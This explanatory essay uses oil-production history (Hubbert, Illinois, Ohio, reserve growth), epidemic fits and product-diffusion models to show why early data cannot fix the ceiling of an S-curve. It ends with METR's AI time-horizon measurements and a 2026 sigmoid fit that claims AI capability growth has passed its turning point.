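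Flooding became as important as they expected. It supplied 70% of the state's 62 million barrels in 1966, according to *Petroleum industry in Illinois, 1966*. Estimated reserves at the end of that year were 344 million barrels, less than six years' production at the 1966 rate. Yet Illinois still produced 28.9 million barrels in 1984, according to Van Den Berg and Treworgy's *Oil and Gas Developments*.

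Illinois has now produced nearly 4 billion barrels in all, according to the Illinois Petroleum Resources Board's *Illinois Oil*, and its output is now small. The 1955 estimate of about 4 billion barrels has therefore held up for seventy years. The state geologists made it by adding up the oil from existing fields, the expected gain from flooding and the oil from an unexplored layer of rock, rather than by extrapolating a curve. Hubbert, who expected a third cycle of discovery, was right that a lot of oil was still to come, but by 1966 most of it was coming from flooding rather than from newly discovered fields.

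### Ohio: oil from tight rock

Hubbert's other example in 1956 was Ohio, where he saw a slow, steady decline after a peak in about 1896. Drillers made the first commercial discovery in the north-west of the state in 1884, in the Trenton Limestone formation. Ohio led the nation in oil production from 1895 to 1903, and its part of the Trenton fields eventually yielded more than 380 million barrels, according to the State of Ohio (2004).

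The decline was less steady after 1956. Ohio History Connection's *A Snapshot of Oil Production in Ohio* describes a boom set off by a discovery in Morrow County. By February 1964, 162 wells were producing 27,000 barrels a day. Norling (1965) reports that the whole state produced 15.9 million barrels in 1964, about two-thirds of the 1896 figure.

Ohio also had tight oil in the Clinton Sandstone. The Vindicator's *A history of oil and gas in Ohio* recounts that drillers had limited success there from the late 1880s to the 1940s. Hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack the rock and sand to keep the cracks open, arrived in the early 1950s but did not produce a boom on its own. The boom came in the 1970s and 1980s, when oil prices were high and the federal government offered incentives to drill, and it peaked at 4,366 wells in 1981.

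Ohio's oil output had still not exceeded its 1890s peak when Resilience published *Ohio was once oil king, but production peaked in 1896* in 2005. Companies then combined fracturing with horizontal drilling in the Utica and Point Pleasant shale of eastern Ohio. A horizontal well runs along a thin layer of shale instead of passing straight through it as a vertical well does, so crews can fracture the rock at many points. By 2019 the state's output had passed its 1890s peak.

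Ohio's oil output then fell, and in 2021 an observer could have taken 2019 for its second and final peak. But in July 2025 the state produced 151,000 barrels a day, three times as much as in mid-2021, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *Crude oil production in Ohio has tripled since mid-2021*. Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Utica Quickly Becoming an Oil Play* credits Encino Energy with working out how to get large amounts of oil from the shale. Business Journal Daily's *Oil Production Soars Across Ohio's Utica Shale* (2026) reports that some of the oil now comes from northern counties that companies once thought held only gas.

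| State | Year | Output (million barrels) | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1910 | 33 | first peak, from shallow fields |
| Illinois | 1936 | 4 | decline of the shallow fields |
| Illinois | 1940 | 147 | deeper fields found by seismograph |
| Illinois | 1966 | 62 | water flooding of old fields |
| Illinois | 1984 | 29 | long decline |
| Ohio | 1896 | over 23 | Trenton Limestone |
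| Ohio | 1964 | 16 | Morrow County boom |
| Ohio | 2019 | over 27 | horizontal wells in shale |
| Ohio | 2025 | over 48 (horizontal wells only) | horizontal wells in shale |

Ohio's oil production kept growing in 2026. The Texas company EOG, which bought Encino's wells in 2025, produced 8.8 million barrels there in the second quarter, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Utica 2Q26* (2026). That was 67% of the state's oil, so Ohio's total for the quarter was about 13 million barrels.

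Horizontal drilling with fracturing clearly increased Ohio's ultimately recoverable oil (URR) rather than just speeding up extraction, because earlier wells could not have produced the additional oil at any useful rate.

### Offshore drilling

Offshore oil is a less clear case, because early estimates already allowed for some of it. L. G. Weeks had placed 400 Gb of his roughly 1,000 Gb world estimate under the continental shelves. For the United States, the Geological Survey assumed in 1953 that the seabed would be about as productive as the neighbouring land. This gave estimates of 9 Gb off Texas, 4 Gb off Louisiana and 2 Gb off California. Hubbert used a slightly higher figure for California and rounded the total up to 20 Gb.

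The allowance for the Gulf of Mexico now looks small. Federal waters in the Gulf produce about 0.7 Gb a year, and at that rate they would yield the 13 Gb allowed for Texas and Louisiana in less than 19 years. Much of today's output comes from deep water beyond the shelf, which the allowance did not cover. Offshore drilling therefore raised URR estimates only where it went beyond what forecasters had already assumed.

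Forecasters made similar omissions for natural gas. Oil & Gas Journal's *Outlook bright for U.S. natural gas resources* lists three sources missing from Hubbert's resource curves: unconventional gas, the growth of reserves in existing fields, and undiscovered gas in the deep-water Gulf.

### More oil or the same oil sooner

A larger pipeline to an offshore field can let a company produce the oil faster and recover its costs sooner, but production also starts to decline earlier, and the field may yield no more oil in total. A forecaster who sees only the higher peak could easily mistake it for a sign of a larger field.

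Better recovery is harder to classify. Hubbert put the recovery factor at about a third in 1956. The main report of the UK Energy Research Centre's 2009 study, by Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, gives a world average of about 34%, and adds that Laherrère had calculated 27% from another source. Recovery techniques may still have improved over those fifty years, because the later averages include many fields undiscovered in 1956, some of them difficult.

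Each additional percentage point of recovery would add about 80 Gb to world reserves, so raising the average from 34% to 50% would add nearly 1,300 Gb, more than the world had produced by 2007. The IEA thought this could take much more than two decades. Reaching 50% would require wider use of enhanced recovery, in which operators inject steam, carbon dioxide or chemicals to make the oil flow more easily.

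Laherrère argued that better extraction techniques had done little to increase the total amount of oil conventional fields would yield. His best example was the Forties field, where the total projected from the production plot hardly changed after enhanced recovery began, as one would expect if the new methods had only sped up extraction.

The economist Michael Lynch disputed this in *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003). He argued that showing technique had added nothing would require the original development plan, including the yield engineers first expected. He also checked 21 large British fields and found that only 7 clearly indicated a ceiling, while some of the others had indicated one that proved false.

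Given Lynch's objection, the Forties plot is reasonable evidence only that one change, made late in the field's life, added little oil. It can't show how much the field would have yielded without the techniques its operators had used from the beginning. There is also contrary evidence from the United States, where a 2002 study of 300 fields found significant growth in estimates mainly in fields with heavy oil, tight rock or a certain type of natural pressure, where operators had used steam, fracturing or carbon dioxide.

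### How much known fields have grown

Reserve growth has added more oil to reported reserves than new discoveries have. In the United States, it accounted for 89% of additions to proved reserves between 1978 and 1990. Sorrell and colleagues collected measurements of reserve growth from several other regions.

| Fields | Period | Growth in estimated recoverable oil |
|---|---|---|
| US offshore, Gulf of Mexico | 40 years from discovery | about 300% |
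| West Siberia, over 1 Gb | 19 years | about 100% |
| West Siberia, smaller | 19 years | 19% |
| UK offshore, over 0.5 Gb | 27 years | about 50% |
| UK offshore, smaller | 27 years | about 20% |
| 186 giant fields outside the US | 1981–1996 | 26% |
| All fields outside the US found before 2000 | 2000–2007 | 14% |

Part of the American growth came from cautious reporting. US stock-market rules, which are interpreted particularly strictly, let companies report only oil they are almost certain to recover, so the first figure for a field is usually far too low. Laherrère considered this the main cause of reserve growth. But most of the estimates for other countries include probable as well as proved oil, and are meant to be about as likely to prove too high as too low. If they were unbiased, engineers would cut them about as often as they raised them, yet none of the estimates for the large British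 fields ended up lower than it started.

Estimates often rose for geological reasons. A 2007 study of 934 fields in the Gulf of Mexico found that about half had grown since 1975 and a fifth had shrunk. Most of the growth came from new reservoirs, which are separate pools of oil or gas within the same field. Large fields have more room for such finds, and the growing fields were on average six times the size of the shrinking ones.

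Two studies of the years 1995 to 2003 roughly separate the causes of the increase worldwide. Klett and colleagues found that known fields outside the United States had grown by 171 Gb, more than twice what new discoveries added there. Stark and Chew put worldwide growth at 465 Gb but classed only 175 Gb of it as reserve growth in the usual sense. The other 290 Gb came from new and revised data, which could include fields the database had previously missed. By their figures, over 60% of the apparent increase may have come from better records rather than changes at the fields themselves.

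In 2000 the Geological Survey added 654 Gb to its estimate of the world's URR to allow for reserve growth between 1995 and 2025, about as much as it expected from undiscovered fields. It had to base this forecast on how US proved reserves had grown, which seemed likely to exaggerate growth elsewhere. But the 171 Gb of growth that Klett and colleagues found outside the United States was 28% of what the Survey had forecast there, after 27% of the period. This supports the forecast, though over half of the growth between 2000 and 2007 came from Saudi Arabia and Iran, where outsiders have little means of checking the figures.

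Prices affect reserve growth too. A 2009 study of gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico found that reserve estimates grew more when gas prices were high, and less in deeper water, where costs are higher. The effect of the 1970s oil shocks is more disputed. In the Oil & Gas Journal, Lynch points out that output in the lower 48 states had been falling by more than 3% a year before 1980 and then grew slightly until 1985. He was replying to Roger Bentley, who held that the drilling boom of those years had found little additional oil. Both could be right, since more wells in known fields can raise output for a few years without adding much to the total amount of recoverable oil.

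Changed definitions can raise or lower an estimate. Hubbert recorded a fall in estimates of the world's coal from about 6,000 to about 2,500 billion tonnes, although the amount in the ground was the same. Surveyors first excluded seams that were too thin or too deep to work, which lowered the total to about 5,000 billion. They then assumed that miners would lose half of the remaining coal, so that the figure would be comparable with recoverable oil.

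Estimates may not keep rising at the old rates. Some evidence suggests that they rise less for newer, smaller and offshore fields than for the large, old onshore fields that accounted for most of the historical increase. In the Gulf of Mexico, reserve growth slowed after 1987, when three-dimensional seismic surveys were making initial estimates more accurate. Anyone who projects past reserve growth forward is therefore also extrapolating a trend, and could overestimate how much oil is recoverable.

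### Production curves that bend for other reasons

Oil production can level off even when plenty of easily extracted oil remains. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil industry, limited how much each well could produce so that supply would not exceed demand at the going price. Between 1957 and 1968, it kept more than half of the state's production capacity unused.

Regulatory limits on production left oil in the ground to be produced later. A logistic curve has no term for such limits, so fitting one to the years when they applied means treating the slowdown as depletion, which tends to make the estimate of total recoverable oil too low.

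Exploration records can be misread in the same way. Laherrère noted that the first 1,920 exploratory wells in new areas of the Middle East found 723 billion barrels by 1980, while the next 1,760 found only 32 billion by 2000. He concluded that little was left to find. Lynch replied that the later wells were largely in different places. After war broke out between Iran and Iraq in 1980, the average number of rigs working in the two countries fell from about 80 to about 20, while drilling increased in less promising countries such as Oman, Syria and Yemen. Governments with decades of unused reserves also had little reason to look for more. Lynch had no country-by-country data on exploratory wells, so he did not prove his explanation, but it is enough to make Laherrère's conclusion unreliable.

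Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal burned mainly to heat homes, shows how large the error can be. Its production followed a bell-shaped curve mainly because demand fell. Output peaked at 99.6 million short tons in 1917 and had fallen to about 4 million by 1983, an average decline of 4.9% a year. At that rate of decline, the mines would have yielded only about another 80 million tons. A federal study in 1984 estimated reserves of about 7 billion tons, more than 80 times as much.

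Customers had switched to cheaper fuels with a reliable supply. Depletion also contributed, since miners had used up the most accessible seams and the remaining ones were hard to mine with machines. That made anthracite more expensive and helped its competitors.

### Is the resource a fixed quantity?

Economists have long blamed such errors on the idea of a fixed ceiling. In 1933 Erich Zimmermann called the word resource "an expression of appraisal", because a substance becomes a resource only when people want it and know how to use it. Deming recounts that the geologist A. I. Levorsen made a similar point about oil at the United Nations conference of 1949, saying that an undiscovered pool exists at best "only as an idea in the mind of the geologist". Hubbert dismissed this as "essentially metaphysical" and replied that thoughts and opinions did not affect how much oil there was.

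Hubbert and Vincent McKelvey were talking about different quantities. Hubbert was right that the amount of oil in the rock doesn't depend on what people know. But his forecasts required an estimate of how much could be recovered, which depends on both what people know and what they will pay. McKelvey was referring to recoverable oil when he argued that ingenuity could enlarge resources unpredictably.

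Peter McCabe, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, gave the argument a more practical form by describing reserves as an inventory that companies restock as they draw it down (McCabe 1998, *Energy Resources*). US crude reserves had equalled 10 to 14 years of supply for most of the twentieth century, and estimates of the wider resource had equalled 60 to 70 years for half a century. Treating either ratio as the time left was therefore circular. But a steady ratio does not show that supply is secure either, because reserves and output can shrink together, and US output fell for decades after 1970.

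Lynch argued against Hubbert's followers that the amount of ultimately recoverable oil is variable and mostly grows as knowledge, technique and infrastructure improve. His best evidence was that Colin Campbell's own estimates of the world total rose from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. By then, companies had discovered more oil in 30 of 57 countries than Campbell and Laherrère had said in 1997 those countries would ever produce.

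The geologists reply that the stock is finite even if estimates of it grow, and that the added oil may be slow and expensive to produce. In 2002, Hallock, Wu and colleagues modelled oil production in 46 countries under 36 scenarios, with world ceilings on recoverable oil between 1,900 and 3,900 Gb. Their 2014 paper, *Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil*, found that after eleven years the scenarios with the lowest ceiling were closest to actual output, while those with higher ceilings had overestimated it by wide margins. By their count, conventional oil production had been declining since 2005.

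This supports the claim that conventional oil output had become harder to expand, but it is weaker evidence for the low ceiling. The model assumed that countries which had not yet peaked would raise output to meet growing demand. High prices and the 2008 recession reduced demand, which could have kept output below the higher scenarios even if the oil was there. The result also depends on a narrow definition of conventional oil, which left out very heavy oil and oil from wells in more than 500 metres of water. The Geological Survey's broader definition added 5.1 million barrels a day in 2008, or 8%.

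Sorrell and colleagues accepted that reserve growth was real and that high estimates of the ultimately recoverable resource were plausible. But much of the additional oil was in small fields in remote places, and no price can make it worthwhile to spend more energy extracting oil than the oil contains. They also calculated that output from existing fields was falling by at least 4% a year, so companies had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity every year to keep production steady.

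Tight oil makes that task harder in one respect, because its wells decline fast. One of Ohio's best wells, in Columbiana County, produced 162,621 barrels in the second quarter of 2025 and 61,221 in the fourth, according to Business Journal Daily. Ohio can keep its output high only while companies find it profitable to drill new wells.

McCabe conceded to the geologists that fossil fuels are finite and that their prices will rise in the long run unless other sources of energy replace them. In 1998 he saw little reason to expect a significant rise in the long-term price trend over the next few decades, but ten years later the price of oil reached a record. The economists had good reasons to reject a fixed ceiling on recoverable oil, but those reasons did not enable them to forecast its price reliably.

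## Why early data cannot fix the top of an S-curve: theory and simulation

Even if a region's recoverable oil were fixed, nobody could work out the amount from early production data alone. Sandberg and colleagues, who plotted how the predicted dates of a world oil peak have shifted, attribute this to a general property of S-curves, whether they describe oil, infections or sales of a new product.

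### Growth and damping

Let y be the growing quantity, such as cumulative production, and y′ its rate of growth. An S-curve then obeys

y′ = k H(y) y

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping term that falls from 1 at the start to zero at the ceiling, U. In the logistic curve H is the bracket 1 − y/U, which falls in a straight line. Other S-curves have an H that falls slowly at first and steeply later, or the other way round.

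A forecaster with early data can usually estimate k well, because H is still so close to 1 that k alone determines the growth. But the ceiling is where H reaches zero, and the inflection point is where the product of H and y is greatest. Both depend on values that H has not yet reached, so the forecaster has to infer them from the small range of H that the data cover.

If the curve is exactly logistic, this is possible in principle. A logistic curve has three unknowns, and three perfect readings would determine them all, however early they came. But damping need not fall in a straight line. Sandberg and colleagues give a family of curves in which H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling:

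H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/U)

Every curve in this family is a pure exponential up to U/2, half its ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of 10,000 are therefore identical until they reach 500. Even infinitely many perfect readings below 500 could not distinguish them or show that either curve had a ceiling.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available data could not determine the model's parameters even in principle. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) distinguish this structural kind from practical identifiability, which depends on the amount of data, how noisy it is and prior knowledge. A model can be structurally identifiable without being practically identifiable. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for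 Epidemic Forecasting* proves that the ceiling of a generalised logistic curve is structurally identifiable, but the proof assumes that the formula is correct and the data are perfect.

The curve with delayed damping is artificial, but a population made up of different groups can behave much the same way. The first buyers of a new product are mostly enthusiasts, and their purchases are a poor guide to what later buyers will do. Sandberg and colleagues simulated outbreaks in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, each with its own immunity and incubation period. Two quite different settings produced the same case counts for 18 days, then diverged widely. Any forecast made in those 18 days should have been the same for both. US oil has also had two such groups, conventional and tight oil.

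Data up to the inflection point do not fully determine the ceiling either. In another of their examples, four curves are identical until they inflect at a height of 0.5, after which H falls at different speeds. The curves level off at 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. A forecaster who doubles the height at the inflection to estimate the ceiling is assuming that the curve is symmetric, but most oil regions have declined more slowly than they grew.

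### Two ceilings and nearly the same early record

Even when the logistic formula is exactly right, a little noise can hide the ceiling. Take two logistic curves that start at 1 and at first double every period, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. After t periods each stands at

y = U / (1 + (U − 1)/2ᵗ)

| Period | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
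| 3 | 7.94 | 7.99 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 2.8% |
| 7 | 114 | 126 | 11% |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 22% |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 84% |
| 14 | 943 | 6,210 | 559% |

If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%, the gap between the curves after five periods is only about half the typical error in a single reading. Even a forecaster who knew the starting value and growth rate exactly, and only had to choose between the two ceilings, would be right about 62% of the time using every reading up to period 5, not much better than a coin toss. With two more periods of data, the forecaster would be right 89% of the time.

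Real forecasters must also estimate the starting value and the growth rate, and adjusting these can hide most of the difference between the curves. A curve with a ceiling of 10,000 that starts at 1.02 and initially grows by 97.4% a period stays within 4% of the lower curve until period 7. The chance of picking the right ceiling from the same readings falls from 89% to roughly 70%. By period 10, the adjusted curve reaches about 840, compared with 506 for the lower curve, with more than nine-tenths of its growth still ahead.

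It is hard to choose between the curves because the damping term, H, is nearly the same on both. When y is 31, H is 0.97 on the lower curve and 0.997 on the higher one, a difference of about 3%. With 5% errors in the readings, a growth rate measured over one period is uncertain by about 10%. More frequent readings would help if their errors were independent, but errors in oil production records tend to persist from year to year.

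Early data can still support forecasts for the next period or two, because those forecasts hardly depend on the ceiling. But data that cannot distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 10,000 are no evidence for the higher figure. Someone who extends the exponential indefinitely is guessing about H just as much as someone who expects growth to level off soon.

Errors far smaller than 5% can still make the estimated ceiling unreliable if the data come early enough. Banks, Dediu and Ernstberger (2007), in *Sensitivity Functions and Their Uses in Inverse Problems*, generated data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 17.5 and a growth rate of 0.7. They added no noise, so the only errors were tiny ones from the equation-solving software. They fitted the curve to a short early stretch in which it rose from 0.1 to 0.2, about 1% of the ceiling. Starting from four different initial guesses, the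 fitting program returned ceilings of 10.7, 16.9, 26.8 and 34.2, although the growth rates were all between 0.697 and 0.704.

### How sensitivity shifts from the growth rate to the ceiling

On a logistic curve, raising the ceiling by 1% raises y by a percentage roughly proportional to how close y is to the ceiling. When y is at 3% of the ceiling, it rises by only about 0.03%, which would be too small to detect in any real production record. At the midpoint it rises by about 0.5%, and near the top by almost 1%. Data therefore start to constrain the ceiling around the time the curve bends.

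Unlike the ceiling, the growth rate k has a strong effect on early data. During the exponential phase, a slightly higher k compounds and soon makes a visible difference. Near the top it makes almost none, since the curve ends at the same ceiling whether it rose quickly or slowly. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* found that logistic fits to a simulated epidemic gave robust estimates of the early growth rate from data running up to the peak. The same fit can therefore give a reliable growth rate and a nearly worthless estimate of the ceiling.

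The timing of the readings also matters more than their number. Sharp and colleagues compared sets of thirty simulated readings from a logistic curve. Sets from the early and middle periods left an extremely wide range of plausible growth rates and ceilings, and they gave a poorer best estimate than sets that included late readings.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a blog post, reports a similar test on a curve with a true ceiling of 1. When the readings stopped at or before the midpoint, the software found no solution. When they continued to 88% of the ceiling, the fitted ceilings still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. At 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. This test is harsher than most because the random errors were 5% of the ceiling rather than 5% of each reading, which made them large relative to the earliest points. But when one reader reran it with 10,000 readings from the early part of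 the curve, only the growth rate became fairly precise, and the ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined.

### Why fitted midpoints cluster near the present

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic person by person and fitted logistic curves to the cumulative cases at successive dates. Until the real inflection point, at about time 20, each fit placed it near the date of the forecast. Before then, someone publishing these fits would have repeatedly and wrongly announced that the outbreak was about halfway through.

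Part of the reason is arithmetic. On a logistic curve, the fraction by which the percentage growth rate has fallen below k equals the share of the ceiling already reached. If the growth rate has fallen by a tenth, y is a tenth of the ceiling. The table gives the time left until the midpoint, in doubling times at the initial growth rate.

| Fall in the growth rate so far | Implied ceiling | Doubling times until the midpoint |
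|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times the present level | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.2 |
| 20% | 5 times | 2.0 |
| 33% | 3 times | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2 times | 0 |

A slowdown has to be fairly large before anyone notices it in noisy data, and a logistic curve fitted to a slowdown that large puts the midpoint at most a few doubling times away. The formula doesn't account for the cause, so a recession, a production quota or a reporting delay affects the fit in the same way as an approaching ceiling. The fitted midpoint also can't lie far in the past while growth is still strong. If the data show no slowdown, the best-fitting ceiling becomes enormous or the software fails to find one, and few analysts would publish that as a forecast. The forecasts they do publish therefore tend to put the midpoint close to the present.

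Analysts may also filter out high ceilings deliberately. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) used a rule of thumb that a fit becomes reliable once cases exceed a third of the fitted ceiling, and warned that fits failing this test probably gave ceilings that were much too high. By the table above, a fit passes only if its midpoint is past or less than one doubling time away. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the paper's ceilings proved far too low. They would trust such a rule only if the ceiling came from independent evidence, and even then would want to know whether the curve was symmetric.

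They see some sense in the method's usual answer, since someone who knows only the present level might reasonably guess that the ceiling is about twice as high. But an S-curve is unlikely to be near its halfway point at any given time, because growth is fastest there. A logistic curve takes less than a tenth as long to go from 40% to 60% of its ceiling as to go from 1% to 99%. So although fitting a logistic to early data commonly places the midpoint at the present, that result is false at most dates.

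### Forecasting the turning point of an epidemic

Real epidemics allow a quicker test than oil because they pass through the whole curve in weeks or months. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a Richards curve to the first phase of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, repeating the fit with data ending on successive dates. The Richards curve adds a parameter to the logistic so that the rise and the slowdown can have different shapes.

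| Data up to | Fitted ceiling (cases) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 60 | 55–65 |
| 4 April | 141 | 116–165 |
| 14 April | 143 | 137–148 |
| 30 April | 144 | 143–146 |

The first estimate was less than half of the later ones, and its narrow confidence interval excluded them all. It also put the turning point about five days before its data ended on 25 March, but the full record put it at about 25 March. The ceiling estimated ten days later was nearly right. This supports fitting soon after a turning point, as long as no new wave follows, and agrees with the simulations that a fit can establish little before then.

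Governments also react to epidemics, and their measures can bend the curve without ending its growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Predictability* with a model in which people move in and out of confinement. If confinement is strict enough, infections peak and decline. If it is too weak, growth slows for a while and then settles into a new, slower exponential. The curve bends in both cases, so the bend does not show whether infections will peak or keep growing.

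A Covid-19 model fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown, followed the past data well but gave only a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak. Active cases peaked around 18 April. The model had assumed unchanged measures, but Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not simply show that the forecast failed. The fit was compatible with both continued growth and an approaching peak, and publishing only the most likely curve would have hidden that.

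Cleaner data did not remove the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic that confinement failed to control, which gave them complete, error-free data. A fit to the growing phase still produced a wide range of outcomes, with a 3% chance that the epidemic would be controlled. They also found that adding data does not always narrow the range.

Single-number forecasts of the pandemic did badly. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that combined a logistic model with machine learning. It predicted a peak in late October 2020 and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Some of the error came from later waves and government failures, which a logistic curve has no terms for.

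Oil production and epidemic curves both bend when people change their behaviour. The effect of the Texas production limits could be mistaken for depletion, much as the effect of a weak lockdown can be mistaken for control of an epidemic. The analogy is imperfect, because infection spreads from person to person while depletion depends on geology and cost.

### Choosing a formula and estimating a market

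Fitting many formulas and keeping the best is not a reliable way to find the right damping term. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) sorted 29 growth models from the literature into three classes by when their inflection point comes. They then simulated data from known models to check whether the usual measures picked out the right one. It was easier to identify a suitable class than the best model. In a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, they conclude that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". The US oil fits are an example, since R² is nearly the same across very different ceilings.

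Their remedy was to combine the forecasts of several models, and the combined forecast tended to be more accurate than the individual ones. Combining forecasts can reduce the error from choosing one wrong formula, but it cannot add information about late damping that is missing from all the models.

Market researchers have measured the bias in fitted ceilings more directly. They often use the Bass model, in which some people buy a new product on their own initiative and others imitate earlier buyers, up to a fixed ceiling on the number of buyers. Van Den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), noted that the fitted ceiling was often close to the number of people who had bought by the last date in the data. Across twelve innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% for each 10% rise in the observed number of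 buyers.

A wrong formula might have caused this, so they also simulated data from the Bass model itself and fitted the same model to it. As data accumulated, the estimated ceiling rose by about as much as it had with the real data. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the strength of imitation by 30%. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, there were fewer data points, or the curve was further from its ceiling. In an analysis of six innovations, adding parameters to make the model more flexible increased the drift, so adding cycles to repair a poor oil fit may do the same.

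Fitted ceilings often drift upwards, but not always. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the Bass parameters can change in the opposite direction, depending on how lopsided the adoption curve is. Adding a standard percentage therefore cannot correct an early estimate.

### What outside knowledge can add

Defenders of S-curves can reply that a competent forecaster uses more than past growth data, and Sandberg and colleagues agree. Their main recommendation is to use as much knowledge of the field as possible. They consider refusing to forecast with fitted S-curves principled but impractical, since businesses and governments have to act under uncertainty.

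An independently known ceiling helps most. The share of households that own a telephone cannot exceed 100%, and a disease cannot infect more people than there are. In an idealised epidemic, where everyone mixes at random, spread starts to decline once the share of the population that has been infected reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. That share is half if R₀ is 2 and two-thirds if R₀ is 3. But R₀ is uncertain early in an outbreak, and real populations do not mix at random.

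Knowing what will slow the growth can make up for not knowing the ceiling. Mosquitoes spread the Zika virus, and in Brazil they become scarce from May each year. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* used this to infer that the turning point of the 2015–16 outbreak would probably come before May. Without an assumed turning point, the fitted final size stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the real one. The closer the assumed turning point was to the real one, the closer the projected total was to the estimate from the full data.

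Past cases can also help. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications of such models and set out a way to combine their results with the first data on a new product. This makes sense if the new product resembles the old ones, but it is less useful for something without close precedents, where outside knowledge would be most valuable.

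*Think before you fit* (2025), a review of the problem in biology, adds that modellers can measure a different output of the same system. Hubbert did something like this when he used discoveries to forecast production.

Knowing one parameter of the curve can help less than one might expect. Sandberg and colleagues tested this by fitting a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1 to five noisy readings taken before the midpoint, with and without knowledge of the growth rate. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They count this as an improvement, but the standard deviation also rose from 0.14 to 0.19. If those figures describe the variation between trials, the typical error was slightly under 0.2 either way. They also assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. The average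 of that range is 1, the true answer, so a method that made no use of the data would have scored well.

Because the stock of oil is finite, H must reach zero somewhere, but finiteness alone does not determine where. Hubbert took his 1956 ceilings from outside the production record, but they depended on geologists' judgement of how much oil would be recoverable.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound when no independent ceiling is available. If damping may set in strongly while y is still small, they would treat the fitted ceiling as an upper bound instead. They also mention Theodore Modis's suggestion to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent years more weight.

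A fitted inflection date can also serve as a lower bound, so a date close to the present means only that the turning point may still be ahead. Sandberg and colleagues consider a false date more harmful than an uncertain ceiling because people act on it sooner. An official who believes an epidemic has just passed its turning point may lift restrictions within days, while an error in the final total mostly affects longer-range plans.

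## An S-curve fitted to AI capability data, and what followed

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the Wharton business school fitted an S-curve to a widely cited series of AI capability measurements published by METR. In *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, they concluded that growth had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted an exponential to the same series and seen no slowdown.

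### What a 50% time horizon measures

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person, rather than the model, takes to do them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take a person from 1 second to 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes 3 seconds, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that had no such timings.

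Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, it would complete 22-minute tasks 80% of the time and nine-hour tasks 20% of the time.

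This logistic curve has a known ceiling, because a probability cannot exceed one. The dispute is about the curve that h follows from model to model.

### The exponential trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which means exponential growth. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly twelve doublings. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240.

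They trusted this slope more than any single horizon because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models. A set with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon together but barely changes the slope. They also saw signs that the trend had sped up, since o3 was significantly above the line and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani, the METR study also considered sigmoid curves and found that they put the inflection point far in the future. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new results, gives two reasons for preferring an exponential. The first is that a logistic fits poorly because the data show no slowing. But a logistic with a very distant ceiling would fit just as well as an exponential, so this is only a reason to reject a nearby ceiling. The second, better reason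 is that with data from only the left side of the curve, small changes in the measurements produce "wildly different asymptotes". Banks and colleagues had the same problem with their nearly noiseless logistic data.

### A turning point in June 2025

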